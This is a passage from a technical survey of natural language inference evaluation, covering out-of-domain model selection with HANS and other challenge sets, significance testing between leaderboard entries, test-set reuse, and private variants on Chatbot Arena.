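If in-domain accuracy cannot identify the copy that works best elsewhere, a score on one out-of-domain set can do so only if models that do well on that set also do well on others. D'Amour and colleagues found little sign of this among their 100 BERT models, where rank correlations between HANS and the stress tests ranged from about −0.1 to 0.2.

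Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied the question with larger language models. They used LoRA to fine-tune four sizes of OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and three of OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion) on 128 examples from either MultiNLI or SNLI. They repeated each training run three times and also tried 64 and 32 examples. The models answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Boglioni and colleagues removed all neutral pairs, so chance accuracy is 50% and the scores are not comparable with three-label results.

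Every model was tested on seven out-of-domain sets: RTE, SciTail, HANS, ANLI, WNLI, PAWS, and whichever of SNLI and MultiNLI had not been used for training. WNLI tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. PAWS contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning because of word order.

Scores on two out-of-domain sets may rise together during training simply because the model is improving at the whole task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured accuracy at many checkpoints and fitted a curve f that predicts out-of-domain accuracy from in-domain accuracy. If xₜ is in-domain accuracy at checkpoint t and sₜ is accuracy on one of the other sets, the residual is

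eₜ = sₜ − f(xₜ)

For example, if the curve predicts 60% on HANS and the checkpoint scores 64%, the residual is +4 points. The partial correlation between two out-of-domain sets is the correlation between their residuals across checkpoints. A positive value means checkpoints that do unexpectedly well on one set tend to do so on the other.

The partial correlations showed no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger with model size, and training on MultiNLI instead of SNLI made no clear difference. Using straight lines instead of flexible curves for f had little effect. During training, the out-of-domain accuracy of the OPT models swung up and down between checkpoints, while that of the OLMo2 models was fairly steady.

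The final accuracies also vary widely between test sets. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples. Each figure is the mean of three runs, using the checkpoint with the best in-domain accuracy.

| Test set | OPT 30B (%) | OLMo2 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MultiNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
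| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT transfers well to MultiNLI (86.0%) but is at chance on PAWS (49.7%). It scores 16 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points lower on PAWS, so which model ranks higher depends on the test set.

The partial correlations are weaker evidence than these accuracies. Each comes from three runs, and neighbouring checkpoints from a run are similar, so there are fewer independent observations than checkpoints. Some test sets also provide little information about some models. SNLI-trained OPT stayed between 48% and 53% on both WNLI and PAWS at every size, so its residuals there may be mostly noise. Noise would make the correlations inconsistent even if the underlying abilities were related.

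Training on 128 examples is also very different from ordinary fine-tuning. A random sample of that size from MultiNLI would usually contain no pair that contradicts the overlap shortcut, so a model's handling of such pairs must come mainly from pretraining. Some set-ups were also unstable, such as OLMo2 32B trained on MultiNLI, which averaged 87.4% on that dataset with a standard deviation of 12 points over the three runs.

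Boglioni and colleagues could not rule out that the pretraining data for OPT and OLMo2 included the test sets. Their checks were mostly inconclusive, though they suggested that the models had not memorised the out-of-domain sets outright. Contamination that affected some sets more than others could raise a model's accuracy on those sets without making it any better at inference.

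## Choosing a model when the target is out of domain

Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on new genres does little to find a model that avoids shortcuts, because mismatched accuracy mostly rises and falls with matched accuracy during training. Labelled examples from the target work better, and about 50 can be enough to reject a bad checkpoint. But once a team has used a challenge set to choose checkpoints, the score on that set no longer measures the model's performance on unfamiliar data. Longer training and a larger pre-trained model have each raised BERT's HANS scores by ten points or more, compared with about three from choosing checkpoints on HANS itself.

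### Five rules and what they assume

A team that has trained on MultiNLI and wants a model for other data has five main ways to choose one.

| Choose the model that is | Sensible if | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| best on the matched development set | models rank the same way on the target as in domain | the ranking may not carry over |
| best on matched and mismatched data together | the target differs from the training data mainly in genre | neither set gives an unbiased score afterwards |
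| best on a genre held out of training | the target is like one more genre from the same collection | many extra runs |
| best on part of the target set | the rest of the target resembles that part | needs labelled target data |
| the last checkpoint | the planned length of training suits the target | does not catch failed runs |

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, so it needs an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. It concludes that a method for out-of-domain data is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its hyperparameters.

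To select a model using held-out genres on MultiNLI, a team would train five models with the same settings, each without one of the five training genres, then test each model on its missing genre and average the five accuracies. After repeating this for every setting, the team would retrain with the best one on all five genres. A search over 20 settings would take 101 runs instead of 20. Selecting on the mismatched development set avoids the extra runs, since that set already covers five genres with no training data. The main reason to hold out training genres is to save the mismatched set for the final score.

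Using both development sets, as Nie and Bansal did in 2017, also makes the choice depend less on luck, regardless of genre. Together the sets have 19,647 usable pairs, which lowers the standard error for a model at 84% from 0.37 to 0.26 points.

### Mismatched accuracy is a poor guide to shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues measured how accuracies on different NLI sets move together during training. Let aᵢ(t, s) be the accuracy on set i at checkpoint t of the run with seed s. They calculated the rank correlation between two sets across the T checkpoints of each run, then averaged over the S runs:

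r(i, j) = (1/S) Σₛ Spearman[aᵢ(1, s), …, aᵢ(T, s); aⱼ(1, s), …, aⱼ(T, s)]

The correlations among matched MultiNLI, mismatched MultiNLI and SNLI were all above 0.95. These three sets correlated weakly with most challenge sets, especially the word-overlap and numerical stress tests.

Some of the 0.95 correlation arises because models generally improve during training. Among the finished BERT-large runs of D'Amour and colleagues, matched and mismatched accuracy were only weakly correlated. The run that scores highest on the mismatched set may therefore differ from the one that scores highest on the matched set, but there is no reason to expect it to rely less on word overlap.

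Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI for up to ten passes and kept the weights with the lowest loss on the mismatched development set, hoping that the change of genre would make this set a better guide to other data. For comparison, they also trained without early stopping. The table gives means and standard deviations, which for early stopping are over five runs.

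| Rule | MultiNLI matched development (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on mismatched data | 83.8 ± 0.3 | 52.2 ± 1.0 |
| No early stopping | 84.1 ± 0.3 | 64.8 ± 1.0 |

Stopping training based on loss on the MultiNLI mismatched set lowered HANS scores by 12.6 points, to near chance. Selecting models by their performance on unfamiliar genres did not prevent them from relying on shortcuts.

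Selecting on loss instead of accuracy may explain part of the damage. A few confident mistakes can raise the loss while accuracy is still improving, so the lowest loss often comes early. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) reports that loss and accuracy both rose during training on tests that combine familiar parts in new ways, and recommends selecting on accuracy. Rajič and colleagues did not try selecting on mismatched accuracy, or on matched loss or accuracy, so their results do not show whether the mismatched set is a better or worse guide than the matched one.

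The same experiments show how in-domain selection can reject a setting that helps on a challenge set. Focal loss gives less weight to training examples that the model already labels correctly with confidence, and a parameter γ controls how much less. With early stopping, increasing γ from 0 (ordinary training) to 5 raised HANS accuracy from 52.2% to 59.5% but lowered matched accuracy from 83.8% to 82.7%. A team choosing γ by matched accuracy would have kept ordinary training. Without early stopping, HANS accuracy was almost the same with focal loss (65.2%) as with ordinary training (64.8%).

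### Training longer and keeping the last checkpoint

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) compared models after one pass through MultiNLI and after six. The figures are medians over six runs with different seeds and learning rates. The HANS columns cover only the lexical-overlap pairs.

| Model | In-domain development (%) | HANS, entailed (%) | HANS, non-entailed (%) |
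|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 |

RoBERTa-base improved by 67 points on the non-entailed pairs and lost almost nothing on the entailed ones. BERT-base gained 40 points on non-entailed pairs but lost 35 on entailed ones, so the average of its two scores rose by only about two points. Much of its change was therefore a general shift towards answering "non-entailment".

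In-domain accuracy also rose for all four models, so a team comparing one pass with six on the development set would have chosen six every time. But a team that stops training once in-domain accuracy levels off may miss later gains out of domain. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that three or four passes were typically enough for in-domain data, while further passes significantly improved results on challenge sets. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT-base for more than ten passes significantly improves HANS scores, although its own experiments use three passes to match earlier work.

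Keeping the last checkpoint avoids selection only if the team has a reason for the training length that is independent of the target. Rajič and colleagues saw that later checkpoints did better on their test sets, but they kept early stopping because their development data did not justify a longer run. A team that trains for ten passes because other researchers got better HANS scores that way is using HANS for model selection, even if it never runs its own candidates on HANS.

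### Choosing with examples from the target

Zhou and colleagues also tested selecting checkpoints on the target data. They used 80% of each challenge set to choose a checkpoint and the other 20% to test it, and compared this with choosing on the matched development set. The results below are for BERT-base, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Test set | Checkpoint chosen on matched data (%) | Checkpoint chosen on the target set (%) |
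|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6 ± 1.6 | 64.3 ± 1.5 |
| Stress test, numerical | 41.1 ± 3.5 | 48.2 ± 2.6 |
| Stress test, word overlap | 59.9 ± 0.9 | 66.0 ± 2.7 |
| Stress test, antonyms | 62.9 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.8 |
| SICK | 57.3 ± 0.6 | 59.3 ± 1.3 |
| Hard SNLI pairs | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 81.0 ± 0.5 |

Selecting the model on the target raised the mean on 11 of the 12 sets tested. The gains were largest where accuracy fluctuates most during training, and close to zero on the hard SNLI pairs, which behave much like ordinary SNLI.

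The spread between seeds fell on five sets and rose on seven, so choosing the best checkpoint from each run does not reliably reduce the differences between runs. A team could exploit those differences by also choosing among the runs. On HANS, the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, nearly all of it from real differences, so the best of ten runs should score about 2.3 points above the average run.

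These gains apply to more data of the same kind. A random split of HANS puts pairs from the same templates on both sides, so the 64.3% may not carry over to other sentences where word overlap is misleading. Zhou and colleagues advise against using results on such sets as benchmark scores, because the sets are easy to overfit.

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared three rules for choosing a model. They fine-tuned seven sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on 16 examples from MultiNLI or RTE, after removing MultiNLI's neutral pairs. They trained each model for 40 passes through its examples and repeated this with ten different samples. They tested on the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

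When the checkpoint with the best in-domain accuracy was chosen, only the largest models did well on HANS. After MultiNLI training, the three largest averaged about 7 to 11 points more than small OPT models that saw the examples only in a prompt and scored close to chance. Choosing checkpoints by HANS accuracy turned up good ones for smaller models too. With RTE training, 7 of the 10 runs of the 2.7-billion-parameter model then did at least as well on HANS as in domain. The scores from choosing on HANS are slightly too high, because selection and testing used the same HANS pairs.

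The last checkpoint typically did poorly on HANS after MultiNLI training, though some models did well after RTE training. The evidence for longer training, which this result seems to conflict with, comes from BERT and RoBERTa models trained on all of MultiNLI, including the few pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut. A sample of 16 pairs would almost never include such a pair, and repeating the sample 40 times adds no new evidence.

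Mosbach and colleagues also asked how much target data is needed to choose a checkpoint. They followed three runs of the 13-billion-parameter model, trained on 128 examples, and measured HANS accuracy on all the pairs and on a random 50. The two measurements correlated at 0.99 over training.

The correlation is high partly because accuracy changed so much during these runs. On 50 pairs, the standard error for a model near chance is about 7 points. Fifty pairs can therefore separate a checkpoint at 50% from one at 80%, which is enough to avoid the worst checkpoints on a set like HANS, where scores differ widely. They are not enough to choose between good checkpoints, such as one at 75% and one at 80%.

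Target data may be more useful for training than for selection. Rajič and colleagues added HANS pairs to MultiNLI's training data but still used loss on the mismatched set to decide when to stop training. HANS accuracy rose from 52.2% to 60.8% with 100 extra pairs and to 94.2% with 1,000. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, using 24,000 HANS pairs for selection added less than three points.

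### Selection rules for image classifiers

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared these rules more systematically for image classification. They collected seven data sets, each with several domains, such as photographs and cartoons of the same objects. They trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

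Eight of the nine methods had special features meant to help with new domains, and the ninth was plain training on the pooled data. Under the same conditions, none beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the selection rules. Plain training also scored 0.8 to 2.0 points above the best earlier results on the four data sets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list a comparison. They suspect four causes: careful tuning, a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and, on one data set, more training images. Tuning is therefore only one possible reason the published gains disappeared.

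The table shows average accuracy over the seven data sets and the results on one of them, Colored MNIST. This data set contains images of handwritten digits whose colour helps predict the label, but the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for finding features that have the same relation to the label in every training domain.

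| Settings chosen on | Plain training, average (%) | Best other method, average (%) | Plain training, Colored MNIST (%) | IRM, Colored MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from all training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Training domains left out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Held-back data from the target domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Selecting models by leaving out each domain in turn did worse than ordinary in-domain selection, although it is closer to the real task. But most of the 3.2-point difference for plain training comes from Colored MNIST, and the average difference on the other six data sets is 0.8 points.

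Colored MNIST is the data set most like HANS, because a shortcut works in training and fails on the target. IRM beat plain training on it by almost 12 points when the researchers chose settings on the target domain, but lost by 0.2 points when they chose them in domain. A method that can avoid a shortcut can therefore still be useless to a team without the data to find the right settings.

In-domain selection remains a standard choice in this field because it leaks no information about the target domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses it for that reason but questions whether it is the best guide. The paper also cites evidence that selecting models by their accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples can work much better than selecting them by overall average accuracy.

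MultiNLI has few examples for selecting a model on such a group. The matched development set should contain only six or seven pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut, which gives accuracy a standard error of about 20 points. Holding out all 261 such training pairs would reduce the error to about 3 points, but the model would then have no examples from which to learn that the shortcut fails.

### Challenge sets as tuning data

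The main objection to selecting a model on a challenge set is that the set then stops being a test of unfamiliar data. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues (2020) raised this objection about VQA-CP, a set of questions about images. Its creators divided the questions so that common answers in training are rare in the test set. For questions beginning "What sport", for example, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test set.

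VQA-CP has no official development set, and most teams chose their models on the test set. Teney and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of the benchmark, which is to imitate not knowing what the test data will look like. The risk of overfitting is also greater than on an ordinary test set, because the best settings for the test data can be very different from those for the training data. A method can raise its score just by avoiding answers that were common in training. Several crude baselines, including one that answers at random, beat the best published results on some types of question.

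HANS has a similar weakness if researchers look only at non-entailed pairs. Rajič and colleagues trained the sentence encoder InferSent on MultiNLI, and at γ = 10 it got 99.8% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs right but only 0.1% of the entailed ones. It had switched from treating lexical overlap as a sign of entailment to treating it as a sign of non-entailment. Its overall HANS accuracy was 49.9%, so researchers who selected models on both halves would have rejected it.

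Two NLI papers on debiasing report tuning on HANS. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) first trains a simple model that uses only known shortcuts, then trains the main model alongside it so that the main model gains little from learning those shortcuts. One version, Learned-Mixin+H, has a penalty whose strength the user must set. Clark and colleagues had no suitable development set, so they chose the strength on the test set, which they called "an important caveat".

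In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) then tuned their own method on HANS to make the comparison fair. Their debiased focal loss gives less weight to examples that a shortcut-only model gets right. All results below are for BERT-base.

| Method | Tuned on HANS | MultiNLI matched development (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
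| Clark and colleagues, ordinary training | no | 84.24 | 62.40 |
| Clark and colleagues, reweighting | no | 83.54 | 69.19 |
| Clark and colleagues, Learned-Mixin | no | 84.29 | 64.00 |
| Clark and colleagues, Learned-Mixin+H | yes | 83.97 | 66.15 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, ordinary training | no | 84.51 | 61.88 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, γ = 2 | no | 83.95 | 69.26 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, γ = 3 | yes | 82.76 | 71.95 |

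Tuning γ on HANS, with five values tried, raised the HANS score by 2.7 points and lowered the score on matched data by 1.2 points. The default setting had already gained 7.4 points over ordinary training, so most of the improvement did not depend on this tuning. But the untuned results also benefited from knowledge of the target, because both teams built the shortcut-only model around features such as lexical overlap, which HANS is designed to test.

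The baseline matters here as much as it did for image classifiers. Rajič and colleagues trained BERT-base models without early stopping and reached 64.8% on HANS. Measured against that baseline, the 7.4-point gain would shrink to 4.5 points. Bhargava and colleagues got 69% from ordinary fine-tuning, which would leave almost no gain.

Tuning on a challenge set can also influence later papers. If earlier research had compared the same methods in and out of domain, *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reuses hyperparameters known to work. Otherwise, it selects them by in-domain accuracy. This is a reasonable way to reproduce earlier methods, but if the original team chose its settings using HANS, the results of any paper that copies them also reflect tuning on HANS.

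### Keeping another shift untouched

It is still reasonable to select a model on out-of-domain data. A company that wants to check summaries of medical records should label some of those summaries and choose the model that does best on them. It needs a second labelled sample for the final score, but it doesn't need to show that the model would also work on unrelated text.

A researcher who claims that a method makes models robust in general must also test it on a kind of shift that played no part in the selection. Clark and colleagues suggested tuning on a development set whose shift is related but not identical to the test set's, though none of their data sets had one. The same three researchers later used an out-of-domain development set to choose a penalty in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), for MultiNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model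 gets wrong.

Two ideas from other fields are useful for building such sets. *The Devil is in the Detail* recommends making the out-of-domain test set harder than the out-of-domain development set, so that a model overfitted to the development set will do badly on the test. In some experiments on clinical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) uses a development domain where the misleading pattern is intermediate in strength between the training and test domains.

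However, a development set may help little if its shift differs from the target's. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased BERT against hypothesis-only cues, accuracy on the hard mismatched MultiNLI pairs rose by up to 1.7 points, while HANS accuracy fell by more than a point. Debiasing against syntactic shortcuts raised HANS accuracy by up to 7.4 points and accuracy on the hard pairs by at most 0.4. A team that used the hard pairs to choose between these methods would have picked the worse one for HANS. The inconsistent partial correlations that Boglioni and colleagues found in 2025 also suggest that performance under one shift may be a poor guide to performance under another.

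Research on other tasks has met the same problem. *Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping* (2022) found that the best time to stop training an image classifier varied widely between target data sets, so an extra out-of-domain development set could still lead to a poor choice. In *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (2022), a model for agents that act in simulated environments did better than the baselines in one group of unseen environments and worse in another. The researchers suspected that they had fitted their design choices to the first group.

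For NLI, a team could choose its model on matched data plus one challenge set, then test it once on a challenge set built differently. The team should report every set that influenced the choice, including those used to tune settings copied from earlier papers, and how many candidates it compared on each. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz evaluated each method on the target domain only 20 times, once per setting, and used only final checkpoints. They also ask researchers to label results that depend on target data and not to compare them with results from methods tuned without it.

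The in-domain and out-of-domain scores should come from the same trained model. Teney and colleagues found that most teams working on VQA-CP retrained on a different data set before measuring in-domain accuracy, which hid how much accuracy the original model had lost.

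## Judging whether one leaderboard entry beats another

On MultiNLI, a lead of a little over half a percentage point is usually enough to show that one trained model is more accurate than another. It doesn't show that the winner's training method is better, because two runs of the same method can differ by that much. Selection can also create a lead, through repeated submissions or private variants that never appear on the leaderboard. Two methods from 2026 estimate how much selection adds to a top score and how many hidden variants there could be before a lead stops being good evidence, though neither team applied its method to an NLI leaderboard.

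### Fixing the claim

The claim that A beats B on MultiNLI can be about two trained models, each with fixed weights, or about two methods of training models. Reimers and Gurevych (2018) distinguish the two in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*. A neural training method produces a different model with every random seed, so the fact that one model outscores another does not prove that it was trained with a better method.

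Someone choosing which model to download only needs to know which trained model is better. A researcher who proposes a new architecture usually needs to show that the method is better, which takes several training runs of each method. A leaderboard entry is one trained model or one ensemble, so a leaderboard alone can only support claims about trained systems.

### Comparing two trained models

The difference between two models' accuracies depends only on the sentence pairs that exactly one of them labels correctly. If model A alone is right on n_A pairs and model B alone on n_B, out of n in total, A's lead is (n_A − n_B)/n.

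Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two classifiers on shared items. It uses only these two counts:

χ² = (n_A − n_B)²/(n_A + n_B)

If the models are equally accurate, χ² exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The counts below are an invented example of two models tested on the 9,815 matched development pairs.

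| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 8,020 | 340 |
| A wrong | 280 | 1,175 |

A scores 85.2% and B scores 84.6%. The test gives χ² = 60²/620 = 5.8, with a p-value of 0.016, so A's lead of 0.61 points is unlikely to be due to chance in which pairs were chosen.

The standard error of the lead comes from the same counts. For each pair, let D be 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average of D is the lead Δ, and the average of D² is d, the share of pairs that exactly one model gets right. The variance of D is therefore d − Δ², and

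SE = √((d − Δ²)/n) ≤ √(d/n)

Two BERT runs choose different labels on 6.9% of pairs. These include every pair that only one run labels correctly, so the share of such pairs, d, is at most 6.9%. With 9,815 test pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is therefore at most √(0.069/9,815), or about 0.27 points. It would be about 0.5 points if two such models were tested on separate samples of this size. Testing both on the same pairs reduces the standard error nearly as much as quadrupling the size of each separate sample would.

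McNemar's test assumes independent items, but several MultiNLI pairs can share a premise. A team can check whether this matters by resampling premises together with all their hypotheses and measuring how much one entry's lead over the other varies.

### How small a difference a test set can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Card and colleagues estimate it by simulation. The researcher assumes a true difference and a rate of agreement between the two models, generates many artificial test sets from these assumptions, runs McNemar's test on each, and counts how often the result is significant and in the right direction.

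If a new model is 2 points better than the old one and the two agree on 90% of items (both right or both wrong), then the new model alone is right on 6% of items and the old one alone on 4%. With 500 items, a significance test has only about a 25% chance of detecting the difference, which is its statistical power. Significant results would also exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average, because only a lucky sample produces a lead large enough to be significant. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the exaggeration factor falls to 1.1.

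Card and colleagues then estimated the smallest improvement over the best GLUE entry of May 2020 that each test set would detect with 80% power. The last column gives the average improvement over a baseline in papers that claimed a new best result.

| Test set | Items | Smallest detectable improvement (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI matched | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
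| MultiNLI mismatched | 9,847 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |

MultiNLI is large enough for the average claimed improvement, but not for the few tenths of a point that often separate neighbouring entries. A rough formula for 80% power is

n ≈ d · (2.8/Δ)²

If one model is right and the other wrong on 5% of pairs, detecting a lead of 0.3 percentage points would take about 44,000 pairs, more than twice the number in MultiNLI's two test sets combined.

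Most of the papers did not report a significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that about 51% of the claimed improvements would have passed one, and that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. They had to estimate how often the models agreed because they lacked most systems' predictions. They recommend that leaderboards publish every entry's predictions on the development set. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark, two entries' agreement on the development set predicted their agreement on the test set very well.

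A reader who has only the two scores can calculate how often the models can differ in correctness before a lead stops being significant. The limit, as a fraction of test pairs, is about n(Δ/1.96)², where n is the number of pairs and Δ is the lead, also as a fraction. For RoBERTa's 0.6-point lead over XLNet on matched data, the limit is 9%. The detectable improvement of 0.67 points implies that top systems in 2020 differed on only about 6% of pairs, so RoBERTa's ensemble was probably more accurate than XLNet's. The top two matched scores at RepEval were 0.4 points apart on only about 7,500 pairs, which gives a limit of 3%. Even two copies of BERT differ more than that, so the scores don't establish which of those two entries was better.

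### Comparing two methods

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, showed that comparing single runs can rank the wrong method first. They reran two published systems for finding names in text, changing only the random seed. They measured F1, which combines the share of names a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

| System | Published F1 (%) | Runs | Lowest (%) | Median (%) | Highest (%) |
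|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

Ma and Hovy reported a significant improvement over Lample and colleagues' system, but their own system had the lower median score across runs. Choosing runs by development score did not help much. For the Lample system, the run with the best development score got 90.31% on the test set, while the run with the second-best got 91.00%.

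In their 2018 paper, Reimers and Gurevych measured how often this kind of comparison goes wrong by comparing a method with itself. For each of seven tagging tasks, they trained the same network 100,000 times and randomly split the runs between two imaginary methods. Any significant difference between the two is a false alarm, which a sound procedure should produce about 5% of the time.

| Comparison | False alarms across the seven tasks (%) |
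|---|---|
| One run of each | 10.7 to 34.5 |
| The best of 50 runs of each, chosen on development data | 9.4 to 29.1 |
| The averages of 25 runs of each | 4.6 to 5.2 |

The significance test worked properly, because the two trained models often did differ in accuracy. The mistake was to infer from this that the methods differed. Picking the best of 50 runs barely reduced the problem, because development scores predicted test scores poorly.

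Zhou and colleagues' figures for BERT-base allow a similar estimate for NLI. The difference between two runs that differ only in seed has a standard deviation of 0.34 points on matched MultiNLI, and differences of about 0.50 points or more are significant under McNemar's test. If the differences are normally distributed, two runs of the same method will differ significantly about 14% of the time. On HANS, the standard deviation is 2.1 points and the threshold is below 0.3, so about 90% of such comparisons would be false positives. A significant HANS difference between single runs of two methods is therefore almost no evidence that one method is better.

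To compare two methods fairly, researchers give both the same search budget, fix the best settings found for each, then train both again with new seeds and count every new run. They should exclude the runs from the search, because the best score among them was partly due to luck.

Welch's t-test compares the averages of the new runs:

t = (x̄_A − x̄_B)/√(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

Here x̄ is a method's average score, s its standard deviation over seeds and n its number of runs. The test assumes that scores are roughly normal, which is a poor assumption when some runs fail. Reimers and Gurevych instead test whether a run of A is more likely than not to beat a run of B, using the Mann–Whitney test, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test if the runs come in matched pairs. The Wilcoxon test needs at least six pairs to reach a p-value below 0.05, because with five pairs the p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.06, even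 if A wins every time.

These tests account for variation from random seeds but not from the choice of test items. The Multi-Bootstrap accounts for both, as long as the team has kept each run's predictions.

Reimers and Gurevych also recommend that competitions accept several models per team, trained with different seeds, and rank teams on all of their models' scores. The leaderboard would then come closer to comparing methods rather than individual models.

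### Repeated use of the same test set

A paired test assumes that the test labels did not influence either model. This assumption may not hold on a leaderboard that has been open for years, because teams see their scores and then decide what to try next.

In theory, a cheater could score well on the test set without any ability to do the task by submitting random labels many times, keeping the submissions that scored above chance, and combining them by majority vote. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) states that the inflation from this attack grows at least in proportion to √(i/N), for i submissions and N test items. For 100 submissions and 9,800 items, √(i/N) is 0.10, so the inflation could be on the order of ten points. More possible labels make the attack harder, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), but NLI has only three.

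Honest teams seem to overfit reused test sets far less. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of such overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) checked this with data from 120 Kaggle competitions. As at RepEval, competitors saw only their scores on a public part of each test set until the end. Overfitting would make these public scores higher than the scores on the private part.

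Public and private scores matched closely in 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In the remaining one, the two parts of the test set came from different distributions. Among the top 10% of submissions, overfitting was typically below one point. Two further exceptions had very little test data, with 90 public test items in one and recordings from only seven people in the other.

This is more reassuring about the overall level of NLI scores than about their order. Half a point of inflation would be small by the standards of Roelofs and colleagues' study, but it is larger than many gaps between neighbouring entries. Of their four main examples, the three with the largest public test sets had between about 60,000 and 530,000 test items, far more than MultiNLI has.

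The ranking can stay the same if every team gains about the same amount from reusing the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested this with 36,000 trained models on five data sets, including RTE. For each of eight architectures per data set, they trained 30 models with random hyperparameter settings, then picked the one with the best validation accuracy and the one with the best test accuracy. They repeated this 30 times with new data splits.

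Choosing models on the test set inflated scores significantly on all five data sets, but often by little compared with other sources of noise. The ranking of architectures hardly changed when all of them had this advantage, but a comparison is unfair if only one has it. Fregonara and colleagues point out that BERT's and RoBERTa's creators both chose models on GLUE development sets, and that RoBERTa's creators also reported results on them. Comparing two scores from data used to choose the models is more reasonable than comparing one of them with a score from untouched data.

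However, every architecture in the experiment had 30 trials, so the result does not cover a team that tries 300 settings against a rival's 30. The language models ranged from 12 to 142 million parameters, so some of the gaps between them were probably wider than those between close competitors on a leaderboard.

### Private variants

A team can also test several models privately and publish only the best. The best-known case involves Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous LLMs' answers. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each LLM.

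*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped, so the published score had the same selection bias as the best score from k runs.

To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance, but a provider allowed to keep only the higher score would still have moved ahead of four other models. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

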